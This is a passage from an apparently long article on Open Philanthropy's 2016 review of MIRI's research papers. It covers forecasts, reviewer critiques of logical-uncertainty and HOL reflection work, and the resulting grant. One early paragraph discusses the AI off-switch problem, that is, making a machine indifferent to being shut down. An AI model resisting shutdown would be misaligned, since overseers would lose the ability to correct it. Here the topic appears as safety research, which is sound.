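| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning* | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (omitted) | no forecast | no forecast | over 40% |

He warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers, but MIRI already had reviews from the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and he expected the reviews of *Inductive Coherence* to be similar. He thought most reviewers would find that paper well written and correct, but would be unsure whether the mathematics was hard and would not quite understand what problem it was meant to solve. He expected the online learning paper to put people off because, as he admitted, it forced a problem into a framework that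 didn't fit it. *Optimal Predictors* was unfinished and hard to read, but he thought the few who understood it would be impressed. The HOL paper left out the AI motivation, and he expected some reviewers to dismiss it as an attempt at something Gödel had proved impossible.

Soares was more hopeful about the advisers, at least on whether the papers advanced MIRI's agenda. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 45% chance of being rated "good" on that question, and the HOL paper 50%. He was less hopeful that the advisers would think the same papers mattered for AI risk, and gave them 20% and 15%. He also gave a 70% chance that Christiano would see *Inductive Coherence* and the online learning paper together as real progress on logical uncertainty.

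He said he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws, though he expected some to think they had found one, especially in the HOL paper. He said he would be equally surprised if anyone called the online learning result incorrect, and one external reviewer did report problems in its main proof. He would be very surprised if an adviser who claimed to understand both the result and exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty still said that the result had no bearing on the question.

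### Yudkowsky's warning about simple ideas

In an email that MIRI shared with Open Philanthropy before the reviews, Yudkowsky argued that difficult mathematics was a poor sign of progress in AI safety. His example was an old joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding an AI's off switch. He thought it was progress to recognise that the joke pointed to an open problem, which is how to make a machine indifferent to whether people use the switch. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal failed, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a large step, because anyone who knew the proposal would know not to build such a machine without fixing it.

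He expected any technique that worked in a real AI to have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long. A reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He saw complicated proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused and grasping at whatever marginally improved its understanding. He compared this with causal models, whose basic idea is simple even though Judea Pearl proved many difficult things about them.

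On this view, Yudkowsky wouldn't have to treat any answer to the graduate-student question as bad news. If reviewers called a paper trivial, it might contain one of the simple ideas that count, and if they called it hard, MIRI was still working through a confusing subject. Both important and unimportant ideas often look obvious afterwards, and the note gives no way to tell them apart by reading the proof. Open Philanthropy summarised MIRI's general prediction in a similar way, saying that reviewers were relatively unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

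On Soares's figures, the reviews could still give Open Philanthropy some evidence of whether MIRI was making real progress. Suppose the figures describe how academics would react if MIRI was making progress, and that academics would never call a paper "good" if it was not. Someone who started out thinking progress was 50% likely would lower that to about 48% after one unimpressed review of the online learning paper, since Soares gave that paper only an 8% chance of a "good". If all seven external reviews fell short of "good", the estimate would drop to about 22%, because that would happen only about 27% of the time if MIRI was making progress ($0.8^2 \times 0.92^2 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.9$). This treats the reviews as independent. In practice several reviewers might dislike the papers for the same reason, such as an unfamiliar setting, so the real effect should be smaller.

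The note also leaves MIRI open to other criticism. A false theorem is a fault even in simple or unfamiliar work, and Yudkowsky's argument is no reason to dismiss an adviser who understands an idea and thinks it irrelevant to real AI systems. He also wrote that the benefit to the world comes mainly from posing problems "crisply enough so that people can see they are open". By that standard the reviews were quite a good test, at least of the papers as written, because they could show whether capable computer scientists saw an open problem after reading them. Soares predicted that most of them would not see one in *Inductive Coherence*.

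## What the reviewers said about each paper, and MIRI's replies

Soares had given *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* only a 10% chance of a "good" rating from outside experts, but it got the most favorable of the five external reviews Open Philanthropy published. The external reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* and the online learning paper were much less favorable, and no adviser thought any of the three papers was clearly more promising for AI safety than other work in the field. Soares replied with 24 comments and accepted many of the criticisms, including a few he could have contested.

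### *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (higher-order logic), Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) wanted to give a reflection principle to a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. A reflection principle is a rule of the form "if this sentence is provable, then it is true". Löb's theorem implies that a system can't have this rule for all of its own proofs, but it can have the rule for proofs in a weaker system. They got a stronger system by assuming that some extremely large infinite sets exist.

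The sizes of these sets are called inaccessible cardinals. Roughly, an infinite size is inaccessible if one cannot reach it by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by joining together a smaller number of smaller sets. The sets built below an inaccessible cardinal form a miniature universe that obeys all the usual axioms of set theory. Those axioms cannot prove that such a cardinal exists, because they would then prove their own consistency, but logicians often assume that one does.

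Suppose a proof checker assumes $n+1$ inaccessible cardinals. A miniature universe below the largest one contains the other $n$. The rules of HOL never lead from true statements to false ones, so anything provable by assuming $n$ inaccessible cardinals is true in that universe. Fallenstein and Kumar's program then proves that such a statement means the same thing inside the universe as outside, so the checker can accept it. According to MIRI's blog post about the result, *New paper* (2015), Kumar had already shown how to get a model of HOL from a model of set theory, and the new step was to get the model of set theory from a simpler axiom.

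Each generation can therefore approve only successors that assume one fewer cardinal, so a program that starts with ten can approve only ten generations. Fallenstein and Kumar also implemented model polymorphism, a technique for verifying systems that replace themselves, which requires an infinite hierarchy of these cardinals.

The external reviewer knew of no earlier system that could support such a tower to any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic, and called the results "an important milestone". Specialists already knew that a system needs layers of some kind to trust its own proofs, and Bruno Barras had used inaccessible cardinals for this in Coq, another proof assistant. The reviewer thought the new contributions were the working machinery and the possible connection to self-updating software. They estimated that about 20 people worldwide had the background to start such a project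 immediately. Someone in that group could probably finish the programming in well under a year, though the time needed for design decisions was harder to predict. The low number therefore mostly reflects how few people combine advanced logic with this kind of programming. The reviewer noted that universities could train a few more each year but mostly taught more fashionable subjects.

The reviewer also found two gaps. Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on a self-updating program, so it might fail at scale in unpredictable ways. They also seemed not to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need. Kumar and his co-authors had already built a verified implementation of HOL's inference rules, so the second gap may have been smaller than it sounds. Soares agreed about both gaps. Kumar was leading a follow-on project funded by the Future of Life Institute,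 but it was going slowly because HOL itself needed work first.

The advisers liked the paper too. One called it a meaningful step forward, and the other said it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. But both said they were not well qualified to judge its technical quality, and neither expected practical AI systems to run into the problem it addressed.

The first adviser thought the obstacle would probably never arise for a system that reasons with probabilities and judges its own reliability by the kind of evidence people use to judge theirs. They also doubted that anyone would understand the reasoning of practical systems well enough to prove strong claims about them. Still, they thought anyone who considered the matter obvious had probably not engaged with MIRI's argument, and they rated the paper "fairly typical" of AI safety research. They found its assumptions less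 plausible than those behind some other work, but its relevance clearer if those assumptions held. This adviser gave no credit for model polymorphism, saying it had not appeared in peer-reviewed work. Soares pointed out that it had appeared in a 2014 conference paper.

The second adviser rated the paper "less promising than usual". They expected advanced systems to use logic where it helped, but not to work fundamentally by proving theorems. They thought a world of theorem-proving AI was probably further off, which made the problem less urgent. Even in that world, there seemed to be easier solutions. Agents could approve successors to any finite depth by repeatedly adding reflection axioms, or improve one component at a time while checking that each kept some fairly weak property.

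Soares replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and quickly found that it did not help, though he gave no details. He said the finite approach did help "in a sense". That approach is very close to what Fallenstein and Kumar's tower of cardinals does, so the easy solution the adviser described was partly the paper's own method. But Soares said that MIRI did not plan to run such agents, so picking a big enough number would not solve its problem. MIRI cared about the obstacle because it showed that the best existing models of abstract reasoning could not handle self-reference, and the researchers hoped that studying this failure would show them what was wrong with the models.

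Soares also denied that relying on heuristics removes the problem. If a heuristic approximates something that does not work, he argued, the approximation probably won't work well either. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people reason by heuristics and, as Soares noted in another comment, more or less trust themselves most of the time. This suggests that a reasoner can cope with self-reference before anyone has a theory of how. Soares still wanted to know what separates reliable self-reference from the kind that fails, which is reasonable to ask before building a machine that rewrites itself. But he granted that there were "plenty of good reasons" to think the problem might not need solving yet, and a funder comparing uses for its money could reasonably have declined to fund the work on that basis.

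### *Inductive Coherence*

An assignment of probabilities to mathematical sentences is coherent if every theorem has probability 1 and the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences add up. Because a coherent assignment leaves no room for logical uncertainty, *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) studied programs that only approach one. Such a program takes a sentence $\phi$ and a stage number $n$ and outputs an estimate $M_n(\phi)$, running for longer at later stages. Abram Demski, one of the paper's authors, had described such a program in 2012. But convergence alone is a weak requirement, because a program could meet it while giving a theorem a probability of 3% until it found the proof and then jumping to 100%.

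Inductive coherence also requires the estimator to recognize patterns. Suppose a fast program can print an endless list of theorems whose proofs grow extremely long. For large enough $n$, an inductively coherent estimator must give the $n$th theorem a probability close to 1 at stage $n$, long before it could find a proof.

The definition has three conditions. The estimate for a contradiction must go to 0. If each sentence on a quickly computable list implies the next, the estimates along the list must settle on some limit. And if a fast program prints sentences in threes, and it is provable each time that exactly one of the three is true, then

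$$M_n(\phi_n)+M_n(\psi_n)+M_n(\chi_n)\to 1.$$

Other patterns follow from these conditions by simple algebra. Suppose $\phi_n$ and $\psi_n$ are always provably equivalent. Then exactly one of $\phi_n$, "not $\phi_n$" and a contradiction is true, and exactly one of $\psi_n$, "not $\phi_n$" and a contradiction is true. The estimates in each group of three therefore have a sum that tends to 1. Subtracting one sum from the other shows that the difference between the estimates for $\phi_n$ and $\psi_n$ tends to 0.

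At stage $n$, the algorithm that satisfies the definition draws $2^n$ random programs, each written as $2^n$ coin flips, runs each for $2^n$ steps and reads the output as a list of claims. It goes through the programs in order and keeps each one's claims unless a proof of length up to $2^n$ shows that they contradict the axioms and the claims already kept. The estimate $M_n(\phi)$ is the probability that $\phi$ ends up among the kept claims. Programs that print only theorems will eventually be drawn and have their claims kept, because by then the algorithm can rule out any earlier program that contradicts them. The algorithm is extremely slow, because at stage 5 the 32 programs already take 1,024 coin flips in total, which can come out in about $10^{308}$ ways.

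The first external reviewer thought the paper was clear and its theorems seemed correct, but did not find the results particularly interesting. The reviewer worked on how people and machines make decisions with limited computing power, and could not see how the definition helped with that. They also doubted that its conditions were the right ones, and asked in particular why anyone should care about lists in which each sentence implies the next. Garrabrant and colleagues use that condition to prove that the estimates along an endless list of mutually exclusive sentences go to 0. This explains why the proof needs the condition, but the reviewer wanted to know why a real decision maker's estimates should satisfy it.

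The reviewer also pointed out that the running time is double-exponential, guessed that any alternative would be about as slow, and complained that the paper did not discuss this. (The later version says only that the running time "may be exponential or worse".) A related objection was that a decision maker who had to act after a short time would be using an early estimate, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no program could compute how close it was to the final value.

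That suspicion is correct. Suppose a program could always tell whether an estimate was within a quarter of its final value. Provable sentences end at 1 and refutable ones at 0, so one could run the estimator until the estimate was that close, then call the sentence provable if the estimate was above one half and refutable if it was below. This would always separate provable sentences from refutable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do for arithmetic.

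The reviewer also objected that the estimator might assign meaningless probabilities to sentences that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, and that it had no obvious place for prior beliefs. Soares answered none of these objections in his comments on the review. He replied only to its closing remark that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer had qualified that remark by saying that they, the reviewer, had not read the other papers carefully. Soares said MIRI deliberately thought about these problems differently from the rest of the field.

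The second external reviewer began with the example of the distant digit of pi and thought the paper was trying to give it a probability of about 1/10. But Garrabrant and colleagues state in their conclusion that they have no reason to expect an inductively coherent program to do this. This misunderstanding by a careful reader supports the reviewer's complaint that the abstract should state the main result more clearly. The reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but allowed that others might feel differently. They asked for natural examples in which the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not, and worried that searching through all proofs would become unmanageable before any reasonable probabilities emerged.

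Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and gave an example. Ordinary arithmetic has infinitely many induction axioms. Solomonoff's ideal predictor, if applied to a list of sentences in the obvious way, treats these axioms as independent and so gives probability zero to all of them being true. Even if each had a 99% chance of being true, the chance that a thousand of them were all true would be only about 0.004%. The predictor therefore cannot take the axioms as given and reason from them, and Soares said that Demski's earlier method had the same defect. The example explains what was wrong with the alternatives, but it does not include the natural probabilities the reviewer had asked to see.

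On speed, Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. It was working inwards from ideals like Solomonoff's, which no computer can run, so "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", "which is progress". But the computability he credited was the less original part of the paper, since Demski's 2012 method could already compute estimates that converged to a coherent assignment. The paper's main advance was the requirement to pick up patterns early.

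The adviser who reviewed the paper thought it significantly better written than most conference submissions. They considered reasoning a possible source of danger in AI, but expected the dangerous failures to be subtle flaws rather than missed patterns. They argued that a system can miss a pattern and still be safe if its probabilities are well calibrated, while an inductively coherent system could be certain of something false, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time. The definition does allow this, because its three conditions concern only limits. Any inductively coherent estimator would still satisfy them if its first trillion stages were replaced with arbitrary numbers.

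This adviser preferred to study real systems. They thought that AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, had a property similar to coherence. If it has a winning strategy from one position, it should also recognise that it can win from any position that lets it move there. They expected that studying how such a program behaves with more search and training would easily produce stronger results than MIRI's. Their example of good research was double Q-learning, which corrects the systematic overestimates made by Q-learning, a method by which programs learn how valuable their options are. They rated *Inductive Coherence* somewhere between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual", but thought it very possible that they had misjudged the result.

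Soares had no objection to work like double Q-learning, but thought other researchers would do it without MIRI. He denied aiming for perfection and said he was using simple models to fill the most basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. This partly fits the agenda's comparison with Shannon's ideal chess player. A programmer can use the full tree of moves to find out which of two practical shortcuts chose the better move, but inductive coherence does not rank two estimators at any stage they will actually reach. The adviser therefore had reason to doubt that it would guide the design of a real estimator.

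### *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*

In online learning, a program predicts the items of a sequence one at a time and improves as the results come in. It usually draws on a set of "experts", which are other prediction rules. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best expert, and researchers call the program consistent if its average regret per prediction goes to zero. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) applies this framework to a machine that uses the results of small computations to predict the results of larger ones. Larger computations take longer, so the delay between a prediction and its result keeps growing. The paper mostly studies random outcomes, for which a correct probability exists, to avoid having to define the right probability for a fixed digit of pi.

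They constructed an environment in which ordinary methods fail. Someone flips a series of fair coins, one at a time. The learner predicts the result of the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on. It finds out how each coin landed only after making all its predictions about that coin. If the learner gives heads a probability of $p$, its loss is $(1-p)^2$ when the coin lands heads and $p^2$ when it lands tails. One expert always says 50%, one is always certain of heads and one is always certain of tails. If the coins land heads, tails, heads, tails, their total losses are as follows.

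| After coin | Result | Predictions so far | Loss of "50%" | Loss of "heads" | Loss of "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | tails | 11 | 2.75 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | heads | 111 | 27.75 | 10 | 101 |
| 4 | tails | 1,111 | 277.75 | 1,010 | 101 |

Nobody can do better on average than the 50% expert, because the learner knows nothing about the coin it is predicting. Yet after each run of predictions, the gambler who called the latest coin correctly is ahead, because that run is about nine times as long as all the earlier ones combined. The 50% expert trails that gambler by at least 15% of the number of predictions, however long the game goes on.

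The first external reviewer asked why the paper did not use the exponentially weighted average forecaster, a standard method that gives each expert a weight that shrinks exponentially with its losses. Soares replied that the coins were designed to make this method fail. He was right, and the paper already explained why. After the third coin in the table, a forecaster of this kind with a typical learning rate of 1 gives the "heads" expert about $e^{17.75}$, or fifty million, times the weight of the 50% expert. It then predicts heads a thousand times, and the coin lands tails. Changing how much old losses count can fix this game, but the paper describes another, with far longer runs, in which the fix it considers also fails.

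The second external reviewer had a better objection to the same example. The paper concludes that no method can be consistent on the coins if both gamblers are among the experts, because it measures regret against whichever expert did best in hindsight, and one gambler has always just been right. The reviewer believed that the usual practice for random environments was to compare expected losses. Each gambler expects to lose 0.5 per prediction, while the 50% expert loses 0.25, so by that measure the 50% expert has no regret and consistency is possible. The reviewer was right to question whether the paper needed to abandon standard measures. But the weighted average forecaster fails by either measure, because it keeps backing the last winner and loses about 0.5 per prediction, while one of its experts loses only 0.25.

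Soares did not defend the example against this objection. He called the review "quite good" and said he agreed with pretty much all of it.

The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares experts only on predictions that each come after the result of the previous one has arrived. In the coin game this means one prediction per coin, so a thousand lucky guesses about one coin count no more than ten. The gamblers then fall steadily behind. EvOp keeps the experts in a numbered list, scores each one against the rival that makes it look worst, adds a handicap for experts further down the list, and copies the expert with the best score. The main theorem is that EvOp's losses converge to an expert's losses on any part of the sequence where that expert is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it makes the best predictions possible given the results so far. This can take a very long time, as in the coin game, where EvOp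 counts only seven of the first 1,111,111 predictions.

#### The errors in the proof

The first external reviewer found "several problems in the proofs" and said that the paper as written had not established its results. The main problem was in Lemma 7, the claim that no rival can keep increasing its lead over a Bayes-optimal expert by luck. The central theorem depends on this lemma. The lemma's proof treats the rival's gains as a series of fair bets and limits their sum with a standard type of inequality.

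The proof described each bet partly by the total number of bets, which depends on later results, so the description might reveal something about the outcome and make the bet unfair. It also applied the inequality to the number of bets made so far. That number is random, and the inequality holds only for a number chosen in advance, since someone who can choose when to stop counting can stop just after a lucky streak. Finally, it assumed but did not show that the steps form a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the one before. Lemma 8 had similar problems.

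The reviewer suspected that all this could be fixed with considerable effort. As part of the fix, the reviewer suggested bounding the rival's lead for each fixed number of bets and then combining the bounds. This works because EvOp requires a rival to prove a little more with each additional bet, so the chance of a large lead shrinks as the number of bets grows. It shrinks fast enough that the infinitely many chances, one for each number of bets, add up to a small total.

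Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the authors, published an erratum confirming that the description of each bet uses only what the learner had observed by then, and that the steps do form a Markov chain. MIRI then updated the paper, which keeps the theorem but now handles the random number of bets in the proof as the reviewer proposed.

#### How hard and how new the result was

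The second external reviewer thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two". The first thought an expert such as a junior professor could replicate them in a couple of weeks, and would need perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof. The longer estimate is more believable, because the second reviewer described the main result as an algorithm that finishes in finite time. That is indeed easy, but the main theorem is about convergence, and the authors had needed a correction to prove it properly. Soares could have pointed this out, but instead he agreed that the algorithm was "pretty easy to come up with" and not a large addition to knowledge.

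The two reviewers also disagreed about what related work existed. The second knew of no other work on unbounded delays. The first listed nine works on delayed feedback and pointed out that one framework, which the authors had described as limited to bounded delays, had no such limit. The current version still makes this mistake. The authors had also overlooked a paper by Quanrud and Khashabi, which they now cite. *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* proved that standard methods have regret of order $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the sum of all the delays.

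However, their theorem does not show that standard methods work in the coin game. Results arrive at the end of each run, so after $n$ predictions $D$ is about $0.4n^2$ and $\sqrt{D}$ is about $0.6n$. A limit on total regret that grows in proportion to $n$ does not guarantee that average regret will fall. The first reviewer was right that the authors had misdescribed the field, but the authors had found a case that this theorem does not cover. The second reviewer was too pessimistic in calling unbounded delays "far too general to be analyzable theoretically". *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020), for example, includes a method for a single learner to handle unbounded delays. The learner knows how late each result was and adjusts its learning rate accordingly. The analysis has to account for the number of results still missing.

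#### What the theorem assumes

The adviser who reviewed the paper saw it as a case of covariate shift, in which the examples a system learns from differ from those it has to predict. Here the learner sees the quick computations first and has to predict the slow ones. Covariate shift causes little trouble if one of the available models is exactly right, because learning from any part of the data will then lead to that model. The paper assumes this by supposing that one of the models, or "experts", is Bayes-optimal. The adviser thought the result amounted to assuming that whatever predicts short computations well also predicts long ones, which at a high level was "already obvious". They rated the paper "less promising than usual" or as having "no special claim to relevance".

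Soares replied that the result had two unusual features, both of which he wanted. The outcomes did not have to be independent draws from one distribution, and EvOp's losses eventually had to match the best expert's on each prediction, not just on average. The first external reviewer had wondered how a learner could tell different types of computation apart without any information about them, and Soares's answer explains where these requirements came from. He imagined running every possible program a little at a time and announcing each result as it came, such as that program 37 had just stopped and output a 1. The learner should pick out whatever is predictable in this stream. He said the paper made such strong assumptions because this task was difficult, and he acknowledged that the setup was weird.

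The adviser has the stronger argument. A learner that only has to match an expert who is already right avoids most of the problem, and the authors left experts who are merely good to future work. They also had not shown that EvOp would settle on 1/10 for the digits of pi, because the digits are not random and they had no satisfactory definition of "random as far as a limited computer can tell". They acknowledged that the theorem did not show that EvOp would predict large computations well. The first external reviewer added that using unlimited computing power to answer a question about limited computing power was "rather intriguing if not self-defeating".

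Even so, the adviser thought logical uncertainty was a very interesting topic and that systems with a better theoretical basis were likely to be safer. After talking to the other reviewers, they added an argument in MIRI's favour. A system could avoid having the wrong model of the world by considering an enormous range of models, but then it could only approximate the calculations, so a good theory of errors from limited computing would help it state its uncertainty accurately. The adviser still preferred to assume that the models would be wrong somewhere and to make systems robust to that. They thought this was an important difference that would lead to a different research agenda, but that someone should be exploring MIRI's approach.

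### The two papers together, and the unpublished reviews

Soares granted that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the online learning paper was "particularly compelling on its own". The papers interested MIRI because each met one of its two requirements for handling logical uncertainty and their methods did not fit together. This is a good reason to read them as a pair, but neither paper proves that the two requirements conflict. The evidence was that MIRI's researchers had tried and failed to combine the methods, which a reviewer could learn only from the end of *Inductive Coherence* and from MIRI's blog. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* noticed the difficulty and could imagine it leading to something more exciting. By the time Soares replied, it had led to the result MIRI published as *Logical Induction* (2016).

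Open Philanthropy published none of the four reviews of Kosoy's *Optimal Predictors*, and Soares's comments do not discuss them. Only his forecast of the reviews is public. He expected mixed ratings, and he expected reviewers to find a number of small bugs in the mathematics. He would have been very surprised if any of them still thought it wrong after writing to Kosoy about the problem.

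## The 2016 verdict, the $500,000 grant and the dispute over what the review showed

On 6 September 2016, MIRI announced that Open Philanthropy had given it $500,000 for the coming year, its largest grant so far. In the announcement, MIRI (2016) described the reviews behind the decision as "generally negative". Open Philanthropy had concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on the agent foundations agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research it would consider supporting. It called the second conclusion "particularly tentative", and some of its advisers thought that versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if researchers pursued them well.

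### What the two conclusions rested on

The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for making advanced AI safe. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to find. They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years. Open Philanthropy reported no such consensus about slower routes to advanced AI or about other techniques.

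Open Philanthropy said the reviewers found MIRI's progress technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The HOL paper was a notable exception, and *Optimal Predictors* got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy also asked its advisers how much work the papers represented altogether, and summarised their answer as roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a student with a supervisor would get substantially more done in that time.

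The comparison is unflattering for an institute that spent $1.65 million in 2015, but it covers only five results, not all the work that money paid for. The five came from a list that favoured newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request, and Soares later counted ten papers on MIRI's agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. It is also unclear how much credit the advisers gave for logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work but had not yet written up. Still, MIRI had picked out most of the five as its most important results, so the other papers would probably not have raised the estimate much.

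Open Philanthropy had good reason to be less sure about the research's relevance to AI safety than about its progress, since it had not asked the academics about relevance. It did not explain either judgment in detail, but said it would write more later. Until then, outsiders could check the verdict only against a summary and nine reviews of three papers.

### Why MIRI still got $500,000

If Open Philanthropy had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, it would have given about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years. MIRI could then have hired four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy decided against this mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations. MIRI was in no immediate danger without the money, since it had about $2.5 million in reserve, enough for more than a year.

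Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it did not fully trust its own assessment. MIRI had worked on the risks from AI for many years while few others did, and few people were qualified to judge its research. Open Philanthropy also thought Christiano might be more optimistic than the other advisers because he understood the problem better. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could do a lot of good, because MIRI was unlikely to get much money from the usual research funders.

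By itself, this argument would justify funding almost any unusual research that a funder didn't understand. It needs some independent reason to think that MIRI might be right, and Open Philanthropy had one. MIRI had written in depth about aligning an AI's values as early as 2001, when very few others paid the problem much attention. The advisers and the staff who decided on the grant generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this. That part of the money rewarded past work and didn't depend on whether the new theorems were useful.

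Open Philanthropy also wanted more people working on AI safety and a wider range of approaches. It expected MIRI to add researchers to the field without drawing many away from places where they might do more good, such as the top AI labs. MIRI's staff thought catastrophic accidents were unusually likely and were pessimistic about finding robust, general safety measures. Open Philanthropy thought it was useful for some people to focus on how the standard approaches could go wrong.

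Open Philanthropy's other reasons for the grant had even less to do with the papers. MIRI had given substantial early support to two organisations that Open Philanthropy now funded, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented teenagers. MIRI's senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought it owed MIRI a "participation grant", though one smaller than $500,000. GiveWell paid such grants to charities that took part in its evaluations, and MIRI had done several times as much work as those charities usually did. Finally, MIRI's research programme was still fairly new, so the research might improve.

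Open Philanthropy could see a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 because it thought that amount would best signal its attitude to MIRI, and it expected to give similar amounts to strong academic researchers in the field, though not to the very strongest. It added that this did not mean MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs, so the size of the grant is a poor guide to what it thought of the papers.

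It had other reservations besides its doubts about agent foundations:

- MIRI might have less to offer in machine learning, where its work would overlap more with what other researchers were doing.
- It had little contact with mainstream academia and, apart from Jessica Taylor, almost no hands-on experience of machine learning.
- It often communicated in an idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way. Open Philanthropy believed that this had made some mainstream AI researchers dismiss the alignment problem, and had made others reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI.
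- Some of its staff had behaved unprofessionally, with similar risks.

Open Philanthropy praised MIRI's early writing for helping to draw attention to the alignment problem, but it also thought MIRI's way of communicating had put off some of the people best placed to solve it. Both could be true, but putting those people off would reduce the value of the attention.

To help MIRI plan ahead, Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance that it would renew the grant after a year. It expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years, and to renew the grant then, it would probably need to see at least one of three things: a stronger and more easily evaluated case that agent foundations mattered, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some new benefit of another kind. Elsewhere in the same explanation, it was stricter, saying it was unlikely to keep renewing its support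 after two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable. MIRI could have met the first standard by, for example, training good researchers for other institutions, but that probably would not have met the second.

### How well Soares predicted the reviews

Soares sent Beckstead his forecasts before the reviews came in, so readers can check them against the five external reviews that Open Philanthropy published. The reviewers did not label the papers "good", "meh" or "bad", so the labels in this table are a matter of judgement.

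| External review | Label | Soares's probability | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence*, first | meh | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| *Inductive Coherence*, second | meh | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| *Asymptotic Convergence*, first | bad | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| *Asymptotic Convergence*, second | bad | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | good | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that Soares assigned to this exact set of results:

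$$0.60 \times 0.60 \times 0.35 \times 0.35 \times 0.10 \approx 0.0044.$$

Someone who gave each label a one-in-three chance would have assigned the five actual results a probability of $(1/3)^5 \approx 0.0041$, so Soares did barely better than uniform guessing. His poor score came almost entirely from the HOL paper. On the other four reviews, he gave the actual results 3.6 times the probability that uniform guessing would have.

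The score depends heavily on the labels. The first review of *Inductive Coherence* raised five objections, and if it counts as "bad", the probability falls to 0.0015, about a third of what a uniform guess would give. The second reviewer of the online learning paper thought it was generally well written, and if that review counts as "meh", the probability rises to 0.0072.

Five reviews are also too few to judge a forecaster's skill with much confidence. Even if Soares's percentages had been exactly right, he would typically have beaten the uniform guess by a factor of only about 2.6. The calculation assumes that the two reviews of each paper were independent, which they may not have been.

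Soares was somewhat better at predicting how the advisers would rate the papers' importance for AI risk. Two of the advisers' four published ratings fall on the border between "bad" and "meh". Depending on which label those two get, he gave the results 1.6 to 2.7 times the probability that a uniform guess would have.

Soares's qualitative predictions were more accurate than his numerical ones. As he had predicted, the first reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* accepted the mathematics without seeing what it was for. He had also expected people to complain that the online learning paper ignored obvious simplifications from that field. The first external reviewer said that the existing framework would have been enough, and an adviser asked why the proof avoided the standard methods. He was also right that opinions of *Optimal Predictors* would differ.

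His least accurate prediction was about the HOL paper, whose reviewer understood it very well and explained why Gödel's theorems did not rule out its result. He also had not expected a problem as serious as the gaps in the online learning proof.

In its announcement, MIRI said the reviews were mostly in line with Soares's predictions, which he had made with low confidence. That is fair for the two papers on logical uncertainty. But predicting unenthusiastic reviews does not show that the reviewers missed something, because someone who had written a weak paper could make the same prediction.

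### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

In October 2016, people began arguing about the verdict in the comments under Soares's fundraising post for MIRI. A commenter named Gregory, who had complained four and a half years earlier that MIRI had few tangible accomplishments, asked about its academic publishing record. He thought Open Philanthropy's review was "fairly damning" on this point. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Open Philanthropy had mainly asked two other questions, whether the agenda was useful for alignment and whether MIRI had made good technical progress on it. He did not mention that Open Philanthropy had answered both unfavourably.

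Gregory pointed this out. He was less worried about the answer on usefulness, because AI risk is hard to understand and he thought it was good for people to try different approaches. He was more worried that the papers were unimpressive. He thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair, given how the papers had been selected. But Open Philanthropy was still unconvinced after commissioning academics and having one of its staff spend a hundred hours on the agenda. It then justified a limited grant largely by considerations other than the research. He also noted that it had given $5.5 million to a new centre at UC Berkeley.

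Soares agreed that Open Philanthropy's explanation was "definitely quite critical". Gregory was right about that, but he gave slightly too much weight to the amount of money. Funding a new university centre is different from giving an existing institute a one-year grant, and Open Philanthropy had said that it might give MIRI more if the case for its research improved.

#### Whether the review tested the wrong papers

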